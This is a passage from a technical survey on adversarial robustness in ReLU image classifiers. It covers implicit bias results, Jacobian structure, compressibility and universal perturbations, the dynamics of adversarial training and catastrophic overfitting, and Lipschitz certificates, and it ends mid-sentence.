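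With $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the inputs have length 28. Changing the network's answer takes a perturbation of length at least 14 in $f_{\text{bias}}$, while one of length just over 1.4 is enough in $f_{\text{plain}}$. But the bias that makes $f_{\text{bias}}$ more robust requires larger parameters. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. With the factors chosen to make the parameter vector as short as possible, its squared length is 1,572 for $f_{\text{bias}}$ and 56 for $f_{\text{plain}}$. A preference for small parameters therefore favors $f_{\text{plain}}$ over the more robust $f_{\text{bias}}$.

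The theorem of Vardi and colleagues extends this to every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network. Take $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ whose inner products are at most $\rho$ in absolute value, with each class making up at least a fraction $c$ of the data. If $m \le (d+1)/(3(\rho+1))$, there is a vector

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \eta > 0, \qquad \|z\|_2 = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right),$$

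such that subtracting $z$ flips the answer at every positive example and adding it flips the answer at every negative one. When the inputs are almost perpendicular and $m$ is proportional to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded as $d$ grows. For random inputs, $m$ can be about $\sqrt d/\log d$, and the length of $z$ is about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. In both cases a construction like $f_{\text{bias}}$ fits the same data and resists perturbations of up to a constant fraction of $\sqrt d$.

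### Why one direction works at every training input

The KKT conditions restrict the incoming weights $w_j$ of each hidden unit. If $v_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight, then

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active at $x_i$ and 0 if it is inactive, with values in between allowed on the boundary. Substituting this into the formula for the Jacobian gives

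$$J(x) = \sum_i y_i\, \lambda_i\, \kappa_i(x)\, x_i^\top, \qquad \kappa_i(x) = \sum_{j \text{ active at } x} v_j^2\, s_{ij} \ge 0 .$$

The Jacobian at any input is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, each with the sign of its label. The masks affect how much each example contributes, but they cannot reverse its sign. When $J(x)$ is multiplied by $\sum_l y_l x_l$, each term $i$ gains $d$ from its own example and loses at most $\rho$ to each of the others, so it is at least $\lambda_i \kappa_i(x)(d - m\rho)$. This is never negative under the theorem's condition on $m$, so moving against $\sum_l y_l x_l$ never raises the output, whatever the masks are. The rest of the proof shows that the output falls fast enough for a short step to change the answer.

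With 784 inputs and random data, the condition on $m$ allows only about five training examples, so Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples and random labels for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the prediction for every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest. Those examples made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained these networks until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far longer than in practice, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory of the limit than for how ordinary networks behave.

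### The same fragility at new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) rules out memorisation as the cause of fragility at training examples when the data form clusters. The $k$ cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. All points in a cluster share a label, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ per coordinate spreads them around the centre. The training set needs about $k$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is enough to include every cluster.

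Under these conditions, every network at a KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. But a perturbation along $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$ with length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$, where $c$ is the smaller class's share of the clusters, flips the predicted class of nearly all these inputs. A different two-layer network, with one unit per cluster and negative biases, classifies equally well and resists perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$.

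A linear classifier with weights $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ has the same weakness. It gives a typical point a score of about 1, and its gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the decision boundary is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ away. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network is similarly sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions, although it could have relied on one direction at each point. With 100 clusters, the boundary is about 10 times closer than it would be if the network had relied on one. If the number of clusters stays fixed as $d$ grows, the theorem no longer separates the trained network from the robust one.

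The theorem applies only when the dimension is very high or the clusters are very tight. With $\sigma = 1$, its conditions require about 1.4 million input dimensions for two perpendicular clusters. With $\sigma = 1/\sqrt d$, a 32-by-32 colour image has enough dimensions for nine clusters.

### Can the same bias produce a robust network?

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep nearly the same data but change the activation. Their $K$ cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They replace the ReLU with

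$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU at $p = 1$. Larger values of $p$ reduce a unit's output when the input points in a different direction from its weights.

Min and Vidal's main experiment used 1,000 inputs, 10 clusters, 2,000 hidden units and tiny initial weights. With the ReLU, the important units lined up with the average of one class or the other, whereas with $p = 3$ they lined up with individual cluster centres. Min and Vidal prove that an idealised classifier built from the two class averages fails at a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ clusters, or 0.32 for 10. One built from the individual centres, with $p \ge 2$, withstands perturbations up to about $\sqrt 2/2$, or 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could withstand larger perturbations at both.

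The units line up differently because of how they turn early in training, while their weights are still tiny. All positive examples that activate a ReLU unit with a positive outgoing weight pull it with equal strength, so it turns towards their average. At $p = 3$, the pull of each example is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle with the unit's weights, so the unit tends to turn towards the nearest centre.

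Learning the individual centres does not produce robustness by itself, however. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of length $r$ evenly over $n$ centres of the opposite class, with one unit of unit weight for each. Every such unit receives $r/\sqrt n$, and together they contribute

$$n \left(\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\right)^p = n^{1 - p/2}\, r^p .$$

For the ReLU this is $\sqrt n\, r$, which grows with the number of centres, while for $p = 3$ it is $r^3/\sqrt n$, which shrinks. ReLU units aligned with individual centres but without biases would still be fragile, like $f_{\text{plain}}$. A robust network has to suppress many weak matches, which $f_{\text{bias}}$ does with a threshold and the new activation does by raising them to a power.

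That training reaches these idealised classifiers is a conjecture, supported by the experiments and by a partial theorem about the early phase of training. On MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, robustness also rose with $p$, but the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. A network with $p > 1$ is no longer piecewise linear.

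### Directions that the training data never reach

The KKT theorems describe weights made entirely of training inputs. Real networks also keep part of their random initial weights. If the training data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input, every gradient update to the first layer lies in that subspace too. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace, however deep the network is.

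This part has no effect on the output at any training input, so removing it would not lower the loss. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that, in a network without biases, a component of the Jacobian perpendicular to a single input $x$ does not change $f(x)$. But an attacker can move an input off the subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a subspace can keep large gradients perpendicular to it, which allow small adversarial perturbations.

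For example, if a one-output network has 784 inputs and a Jacobian of initial length 1, and the data lie in a subspace with a quarter of the input dimensions, the part of the Jacobian outside the subspace initially has a typical length of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. If training raises the score at some image to 3 while roughly preserving the later weights and the masks, a perturbation of length 3.5 outside the subspace is enough to bring the score to zero. By comparison, an image whose pixels have typical size 1 has length 28.

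These leftover directions are compatible with the KKT theorems, which describe infinitely long training. The learned part of the weights grows without limit while the leftover part stays the same size, so the leftover share tends to zero. But this can take a very long time. For a linear classifier, Vardi notes that the distance to the limiting direction generally shrinks only as $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps would therefore take about a million steps. Smaller initial weights reduce the leftover part from the start. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes it because no gradient restores it.

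### One perturbation for many images or networks

A universal perturbation changes a network's answer at many inputs, and a transferable one works on several networks. The theorems for two-layer networks predict both kinds. The direction $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ depends only on the data distribution, so it works, up to its sign, at nearly every input and on every network that gradient flow might reach.

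Transfer between networks is a more informative prediction than universality. Even before training, a two-layer ReLU network has one direction, the unmasked product of its weights, that lowers the output at almost every input. Universality in such a network therefore need not come from the data. But these directions are unrelated in two random networks, so if an attack transfers between networks with different initial weights, the networks must share something that came from their training data or architecture. Perturbations that rely on leftover initial weights outside the data's subspace should not transfer.

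Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transferred partially between digit classifiers trained on separate data. This fits a mixture of shared and network-specific directions, but their experiment did not separate the two.

Deep networks have only a very weak shared direction before training, so that direction alone does not explain why the single perturbation that Khrulkov and Oseledets built from singular vectors works on so many photographs. The first weight matrix, $W_1$, may help explain it, because it is the same at every input. The full Jacobian is $J(x) = A(x)\,W_1$, where $A(x)$ contains all the masks and later weights. If one singular value of $W_1$ is much larger than the rest, $W_1$ strongly amplifies the matching input direction at every image. That direction will dominate $J(x)$ as long as the masks and later layers do not cancel it.

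### Compressible networks have a few sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues tested this mechanism in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They call a layer compressible if a few of its singular values, or a few of its units, account for most of the magnitude of its weights. Engineers value this property because they can remove the rest of the layer with little loss of accuracy.

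Compressibility affects attacks through the operator norm. Let $F$ be the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the matrix has $h$ singular values, its $\ell_2$ operator norm is $F/\sqrt h$ when they are all equal and $F$ when only one is nonzero. So in a layer with 400 singular values, concentrating the same $F$ in one direction makes the layer up to 20 times more sensitive.

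The first experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST. A penalty on the sum of the singular values made the layer more compressible, while rescaling kept $F$ constant. Robust accuracy fell sharply as the penalty increased. The attacks also aligned more closely with the leading singular vectors and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer, as the explanation predicts.

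A second experiment separated universal perturbations from ordinary ones:

| Change to the network | Ordinary attacks | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| More compressible, same $F$ | stronger | stronger |
| Larger $F$, no added compressibility | stronger | no similar increase |

This is good evidence that a few dominant directions help produce universal perturbations. Robustness also weakened in convolutional networks and transformers, and the effect carried over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was.

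Their theory predicts the trend better than the size of the effect. In a network with two hidden layers, their bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack. But for a layer with $k$ equal singular values and the rest zero, the bound on the operator norm is $F\sqrt h/k$, while the true norm is $F/\sqrt k$. With $h = 400$ and $k = 4$, the bound is ten times too large.

Holding $F$ constant also makes the effect easier to see, because concentrating a fixed total must raise the largest singular value. Without this control, the group lasso, a common penalty for removing units, both concentrates the weights and shrinks them. These two effects partly offset each other, though robustness still fell in the end. Most of these experiments made the networks compressible on purpose, but ordinary training can have a similar effect in at least one simple case. Vardi cites a proof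 that in deep linear networks, which have no activations, gradient flow drives every weight matrix before the last towards rank one.

### When the Jacobian lines up with the input itself

A network can be robust even when its Jacobian is built from the data. In a one-output network without biases, the predicted distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary, divided by the length of $x$, is the absolute cosine of the angle between $x$ and the Jacobian row $g$. In a random network, the median absolute cosine is about $0.67/\sqrt d$. If $g$ is the signed sum of $k$ perpendicular cluster centres, the absolute cosine is about $1/\sqrt k$ at each centre, which matches the distance in the theorem of Frei and colleagues. If $g$ is parallel to $x$, the absolute cosine is 1, and the nearest predicted boundary point is the zero input.

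Walker and colleagues study this last case, which they call normal alignment, where each row of the Jacobian at every training input is a multiple of that input. They prove that normal alignment minimises the training loss under a limit on the size of the Jacobian and the offset, if the model can adjust its loss at each example separately. They also prove that it maximises the distance to the boundary under a limit on the offset relative to the Jacobian. The second proof treats the affine map at $x$ as if it applied everywhere, so it doesn't cover what happens after a mask changes.

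That limitation can be serious. Suppose we add a bias of $-0.001$ to every unit of $f_{\text{plain}}$, with $d = 784$. Exactly one unit is now active at each training input, so the Jacobian there is perfectly aligned with the input, and the affine map puts the boundary at a distance of 28. But a perturbation of length 2, which moves the input by 0.1 towards each of the 392 inputs of the opposite class, switches on all their units and flips the answer. Alignment protects an input only if the surrounding linear region is large enough, or if the units that switch on outside it do little to push the output towards the opposite class.

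Walker and colleagues measured alignment as the average absolute cosine between each input and the leading singular vector of the Jacobian at that input. In networks trained on part of MNIST, alignment fell as they added more altered copies of the training images. On a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, larger networks were more aligned, but the CIFAR-10 networks were trained robustly, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

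Their direct comparison of alignment and robustness uses kernel machines on tabular data instead of ReLU networks. The version designed to encourage alignment had a higher average cosine (0.38 vs. 0.31), a lower attack success rate (68.3% vs. 71.6%) and lower test accuracy (83.2% vs. 84.9%). The two versions started from different feature matrices, so the small gain in robustness may not come from alignment alone.

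## What does adversarial training do to the Jacobian?

Ordinary training places no direct limit on the Jacobian. Adversarial training does, because it replaces the loss at each training input with the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y) \Big] .$$

To first order in $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum is

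$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_q, \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J(x)^\top (s - e_y),$$

where $q$ is the dual of $p$. The extra term penalises the Jacobian at each training input, though only in the combination of rows that affects the loss.

With two classes, the worst cross-entropy loss inside a linear region is exactly $\ln(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\|g\|_q})$, where $m$ is the margin and $g$ is its gradient, because the attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. When $\varepsilon\|g\|_q = 1$, the attack raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.313 at a margin of 2, but only from 0.00005 to 0.00012 at a margin of 10. Adversarial training therefore pushes hardest to shrink the Jacobian at inputs near the decision boundary. It can also lower the loss by raising the margin instead of shrinking the gradient, since the attack fails whenever $m > \varepsilon\|g\|_q$.

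### The equivalence with an operator-norm penalty

Roth and colleagues prove an exact result for a different adversarial loss, the size of the change in the scores, $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_q$, where $q$ is now any output norm. Inside one linear region its maximum is $\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_{p\to q}$. Their theorem equates PGD training on this loss with a penalty on the operator norm at each training input, computed by an iteration called the power method. It has three conditions:

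- The whole budget around $x$ lies in one linear region.
- The PGD step size tends to infinity, so that after projection only the latest gradient matters.
- The norms $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or $\infty$.

When both norms are $\ell_2$, the gradient of $\|J\delta\|_2$ points along $J^\top J\delta$. Each very long step therefore replaces $\delta$ with $J^\top J\delta$, rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ scales the component along each singular vector $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. If $\sigma_1$ is twice $\sigma_2$, the component along $v_1$ grows by a factor of 4 relative to the component along $v_2$ at every step, or by a factor of about a million over ten steps.

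The theorem equates the training with the iteration, but the iteration does not always find the operator norm. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with an $\ell_2$ budget and an $\ell_\infty$ output norm. The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has norm 2, but with probability about 0.295, the random starting point changes the second output more than the first. Every later step then follows the second row, and the iteration returns 1. For the three norm pairs that make the problem NP-hard, no short iteration is likely to succeed on every matrix.

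The first condition is the hardest to meet, because perturbations of realistic size cross many region boundaries. Roth and colleagues argue that a nearly constant Jacobian is enough. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network, comparing adversarial training with an explicit penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value, tuned to give the same clean accuracy. The two networks were equally robust to a 10-step attack, and their Jacobians had much smaller singular values than an ordinary network's. Penalising the norms of the separate weight matrices barely changed the Jacobian's singular values.

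They also found that adversarially trained networks were much more linear around test images. But they measured the absolute gap between the actual and predicted features, which shrinks with the Jacobian even if the relative error stays the same. Szymkowiak and colleagues made relative measurements and found that adversarial training barely extended the useful range of ResNet-50's Jacobian. The activation masks give better evidence that the linear regions themselves grow. When Roth and colleagues added noise to test images, more units kept their state in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one, but adversarial training made no difference around random points far from the data.

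### How the weights shrink early in training

Kumano and colleagues used the operator norm to predict how the weights of a random network change when adversarial training begins. They add the largest output change to the ordinary loss, and then replace it with their bound $\varepsilon\beta\omega^{L/2}$, where $\beta$ depends on the norms and dimensions. In a plain network with $L$ layers of width $N$, the gain is $\omega = \alpha\sigma_w^2 = \frac{\alpha}{LN}\sum W^2$, summed over all the weights. The derivative of the bound with respect to any one weight is therefore

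$$\varepsilon\beta \cdot \frac{L}{2}\,\omega^{L/2-1} \cdot \frac{2\alpha}{LN}\,W = \frac{\varepsilon\alpha\beta\,\omega^{L/2-1}}{N}\,W .$$

Gradient descent on this term shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Starting from $\omega = 1$, the variance falls linearly:

$$\sigma_w^2(t) \approx \sigma_w^2(0)\left(1 - c\,\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{N}\,t\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. A larger budget speeds up the decline and a wider network slows it down. The constant $c$ is 1 for the ReLU, but the published formula has $1/2$, because the derivation drops a factor of 2 when squaring the updated weight. Only the scaling with $\varepsilon$, $N$ and $t$ is therefore secure.

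The law assumes that the network is very wide, that $t$ is much smaller than $N$, that the weights remain independent Gaussians, and that the ordinary loss does not affect their variance on average. It also uses a bound in place of the true adversarial loss, which matters less for the overall size of the weights than for which weights shrink. Without biases, multiplying all the trainable weights by a factor $k$ multiplies the output change by $k^L$. It follows that $\sum W\,\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}/\partial W = L\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the true adversarial loss, so the sum of squared weights falls at a rate set by the size of that loss. However, the true gradient could concentrate on the few directions that an attacker uses, instead of shrinking all the weights evenly.

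Kumano and colleagues tested the law on 10-layer networks learning handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The variance closely followed the law's prediction and fell more slowly at width 2,000 than at width 1,000. It fell by less than 0.1% over 2,000 steps, so the experiment tests the law only at the very beginning of training.

### Why deep, narrow networks stop learning

In a plain network, the mean squared gradient changes by a factor of $\omega^L$ between the last layer and the first. A small fall in $\omega$ therefore compounds over the layers. Kumano and colleagues count a network as untrainable once $\omega^L$ drops below some small number $\mu$. With their constants, the linear law predicts that this happens at

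$$t = \frac{(1 - \mu^{1/L})\,N}{\varepsilon\alpha\beta},$$

which for large $L$ is proportional to $N/(\varepsilon\beta L)$. Deep, narrow networks with a large budget should fail first. In a residual network the gain is $1 + \alpha\sigma_w^2$, so smaller weights only bring it closer to 1 and the gradients cannot vanish.

In experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training of a plain 20-layer network failed at width 256 but succeeded at width 512. Ordinary training succeeded at every depth and width tested. The paper's main text gives the perturbation budget as $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

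However, the theory does not predict where the boundary lies. Kumano and colleagues chose $t = 160$ because it fitted the results with $\mu = 0.0001$. An appendix gives the budget $\varepsilon$ as 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the formula agrees only with the smaller value. At depth 20, the formula puts the boundary at a width of about 480 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 1,450 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

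The linear law is also unreliable by the time gradients vanish. As $\omega$ falls, so does the adversarial loss, which is proportional to $\omega^{L/2}$, and the weights then shrink more slowly. Solving the same equation without the linear approximation shows that, at depth 20, $\omega^L$ takes about 19 times as long to reach 0.0001 as the linear law predicts, and by then the adversarial loss has fallen to 1% of its initial value. The experiments support the claim that depth hurts and width helps, but vanishing gradients may not be the whole reason.

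### Capacity and width

Kumano and colleagues also predict that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity, which they measure by the Fisher–Rao norm. This is $w^\top F w$, where $w$ lists all the weights and $F = \sum_i (\partial f_i/\partial w)^\top(\partial f_i/\partial w)$. Up to constants, their result for a plain network is

$$\text{capacity} \sim L - \frac{tL^2}{N} .$$

A deeper network starts with more capacity but loses it faster, while a wider network keeps it longer. Measurements over 500 training steps showed the same trends.

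This is doubtful evidence about what the network can learn. In a network without biases, the outputs scale as the $L$th power of the weights, so the Fisher–Rao norm is exactly $L^2\|f(x)\|_2^2$. Its expected value grows as $L^2$ rather than the published $L$, which comes from treating the derivatives for different weights as unrelated. The measurements also used only the diagonal of $F$. Either way, the norm falls because the outputs get smaller, and multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change the network's predictions.

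The results for fully trained networks are more direct. Kumano and colleagues trained residual networks adversarially on MNIST for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1:

| Width | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.9% |

Networks with the same $LN^2$, where $L$ is depth and $N$ is width, have the same number of weights. A network with width 500 and depth 5 reached 79.2% robust accuracy, while one of equal size with width 250 and depth 20 reached only 48.1%. Results on small images of clothing were similar.

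Width mattered more than depth here, but the capacity formula does not explain the results. Going from depth 5 to depth 20 at width 500 multiplied $L^2/N$ by 16 and lowered accuracy by 6 points. Halving the width at depth 5 only doubled $L^2/N$ but lowered accuracy by 33 points.

Wu and colleagues reported in 2021 that wider networks are not necessarily more robust after adversarial training, because their outputs are less stable under perturbation. Kumano and colleagues reconcile this with their own finding by proposing that width increases both instability and capacity. They suggest that instability dominated in Wu and colleagues' large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, while capacity dominated in their own fully connected networks on simpler images. This is possible, but they did not test it, and two opposing effects of unknown size could explain either result.

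### Why repeated attack steps make training harder

Smaller weights are not the only obstacle. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, trace the difficulty to the way an attack builds up over many steps. They hold the masks fixed, so the scores are linear in the input, but the cross-entropy loss is still curved. Let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. A displacement $\delta$ changes the loss gradient by about $H\delta$, so each step makes the next one longer. After $k$ plain gradient steps of size $\eta$,

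$$\delta = \sum_i \frac{(1 + \eta\lambda_i)^k - 1}{\lambda_i}\,(v_i \cdot \nabla_x\mathcal{L})\,v_i .$$

Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the initial gradient is equally large in both. The first step moves equally far in both directions, but after 50 steps the perturbation is 18 times as large in the first direction as in the second. A weak attack therefore follows the initial gradient, while a strong one turns towards the few directions of greatest curvature.

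With two classes, the only nonzero eigenvalue is $\pi(1-\pi)\|g\|_2^2$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the correct class. It is largest for inputs where the network is unconfident and the gradient is large. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a few such inputs dominate the weight updates, and that their influence grows exponentially with attack strength. They add that larger perturbations increase the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so training tends to oscillate.

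The exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. The formula assumes that the curvature keeps its starting value, but the length of the two-class loss gradient is $(1-\pi)\|g\|_2$, which can never exceed $\|g\|_2$. Starting from a completely unconfident input, where $\pi = 1/2$, the length can at most double. Unconfident inputs may still dominate because the gradients at confident ones start out tiny.

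In tests on MNIST, the inputs with the highest predicted influence contributed most to the updates. Across 16 small ReLU networks, the theory predicted one measure of the training effect with an average error of about 10%. A weight change of a given length altered the gradient much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues show that standard PGD reduces the imbalance between inputs by fixing the length of each step. The work does not establish how much of the difficulty remains on larger datasets with standard attacks.

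### The sudden failure of single-step training

Adversarial training with 10-step PGD takes 11 backward passes per batch, while training with FGSM takes two. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget if the loss gradient is constant there. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how close the gradient is to constant using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at a random point within the budget.

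They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a budget of $8/255$. For about 22 epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within a single epoch, the network lost all its robustness:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network has become so non-linear within the perturbation budget that the gradient at $x$ no longer leads to damaging perturbations. FGSM then produces harmless examples, and the collapse doesn't show up in the training loss because the loss is computed only on those examples.

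Another reason single-step training fails, according to Roth and colleagues, is that one step of the power method approximates the leading singular vector poorly. But FGSM did almost as much damage as PGD until the collapse, so a poor approximation was not the problem at the start.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of only four filters, and traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image the filter's outputs were mostly negative, so nearly all its units were inactive, but a little noise activated almost half of them. If 10 units with equal outgoing weights are active on the clean image and 500 on the noisy one, the cosine between the two gradients is at most $10/\sqrt{10 \cdot 500} \approx 0.14$. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from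 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not identify specific filters responsible for the collapse.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed an early remedy that starts FGSM from a random point in the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget that worked from $6/255$ to $9/255$, but robust accuracy was zero at $10/255$. They argue that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation. Plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy when its step was cut from $8/255$ to $7/255$, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

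Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the misalignment itself:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x, y),\, \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is now uniform random noise within the budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it does not force the Jacobian to be small. It leaves that to the adversarial examples, which it keeps effective. GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets of up to $32/255$, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It also made FGSM training about three times slower, because it has to differentiate through the gradient, which uses up much of the saving over PGD.

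*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that aligning the scores instead of the gradients takes half the training time and gives better results. Adding noise to the inputs without any alignment penalty also prevented the collapse, apparently by making the network more locally linear.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compares 20 fast methods, including a new one, under AutoAttack at $8/255$. A selection of the results, with PGD training for reference, is:

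| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET, an earlier fast method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

GradAlign therefore still works, but it scores two to three points below the best method. Pan also helped develop LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

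Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. Pan saved the network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32, which agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent has little gradient to move the weights back.

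*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features shared between classes during the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognise. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity. That loss explains why the attack fails, but not why training produces a network that is less locally linear.

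Pan's method penalizes differences between the network's scores for clean and perturbed images, and resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, though Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets cannot restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

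## Can a defence limit the Jacobian directly?

Adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian indirectly, by training on the perturbations that a large Jacobian makes possible. A defence could instead constrain or penalise the Jacobian itself, without searching for perturbations, but it has to limit the right quantity. Inside a linear region, the distance from an input to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their Jacobian rows. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles both the gap and the norm but leaves the distance unchanged, so a small gradient norm alone does not show that the network is robust.

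Penalizing the Jacobian's norm can favour scaling down a network's outputs, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 at some image and a gradient of length 5, so the boundary is 2 away. Halving the outputs cuts a penalty on the squared gradient length by 75% and raises the cross-entropy loss only from 0.00005 to 0.0067, but the boundary is still 2 away. Halving the outputs raises the loss more when margins are small, from 0.13 to 0.31 for a margin of 2. The penalty pushes the network to shrink its gradient relative to its margin only once margins are small.

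Kumano and colleagues make a similar argument about initial weights. As described earlier, smaller input weights shrink the network's response to the image as well as to the attack, and so do smaller hidden and output weights. If each hidden weight has variance $2/N^2$ instead of $2/N$, the layer gain falls from 1 to $1/N$. After ten layers of width 1,000, the part of the output that comes from the image is typically about $10^{-15}$. Without biases, the smaller weights change neither the network's answers nor the distance from each image to the decision boundary. With biases of the usual size, the network becomes harder to attack, but only because it gives nearly the same output for every image.

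### A guarantee from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant solves the scaling problem, because it grows and shrinks with the outputs. Let $\Lambda$ be the constant of the whole score vector, with input and output changes both measured in $\ell_2$. Moving the input by $r$ then moves the score vector by at most $\Lambda r$. The margin $m(x)$ is the difference between two entries of that vector, so it falls by at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda r$. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

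$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,\Lambda} .$$

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call this radius a certificate and give a version for every $\ell_p$ norm, with $2^{1/q}$ in place of $\sqrt2$. The certificate holds however many region boundaries the perturbation crosses, unlike the affine formula for the distance. If $\Lambda$ is known, computing the certificate takes one evaluation of the network. By comparison, deciding exactly whether a ReLU network gives the same answer for every perturbation within a given budget is NP-complete.

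A certificate guarantees that the network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least $\varepsilon$. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound.

The difficulty is finding $\Lambda$. A mask never lengthens a vector, so the norm of the Jacobian is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices:

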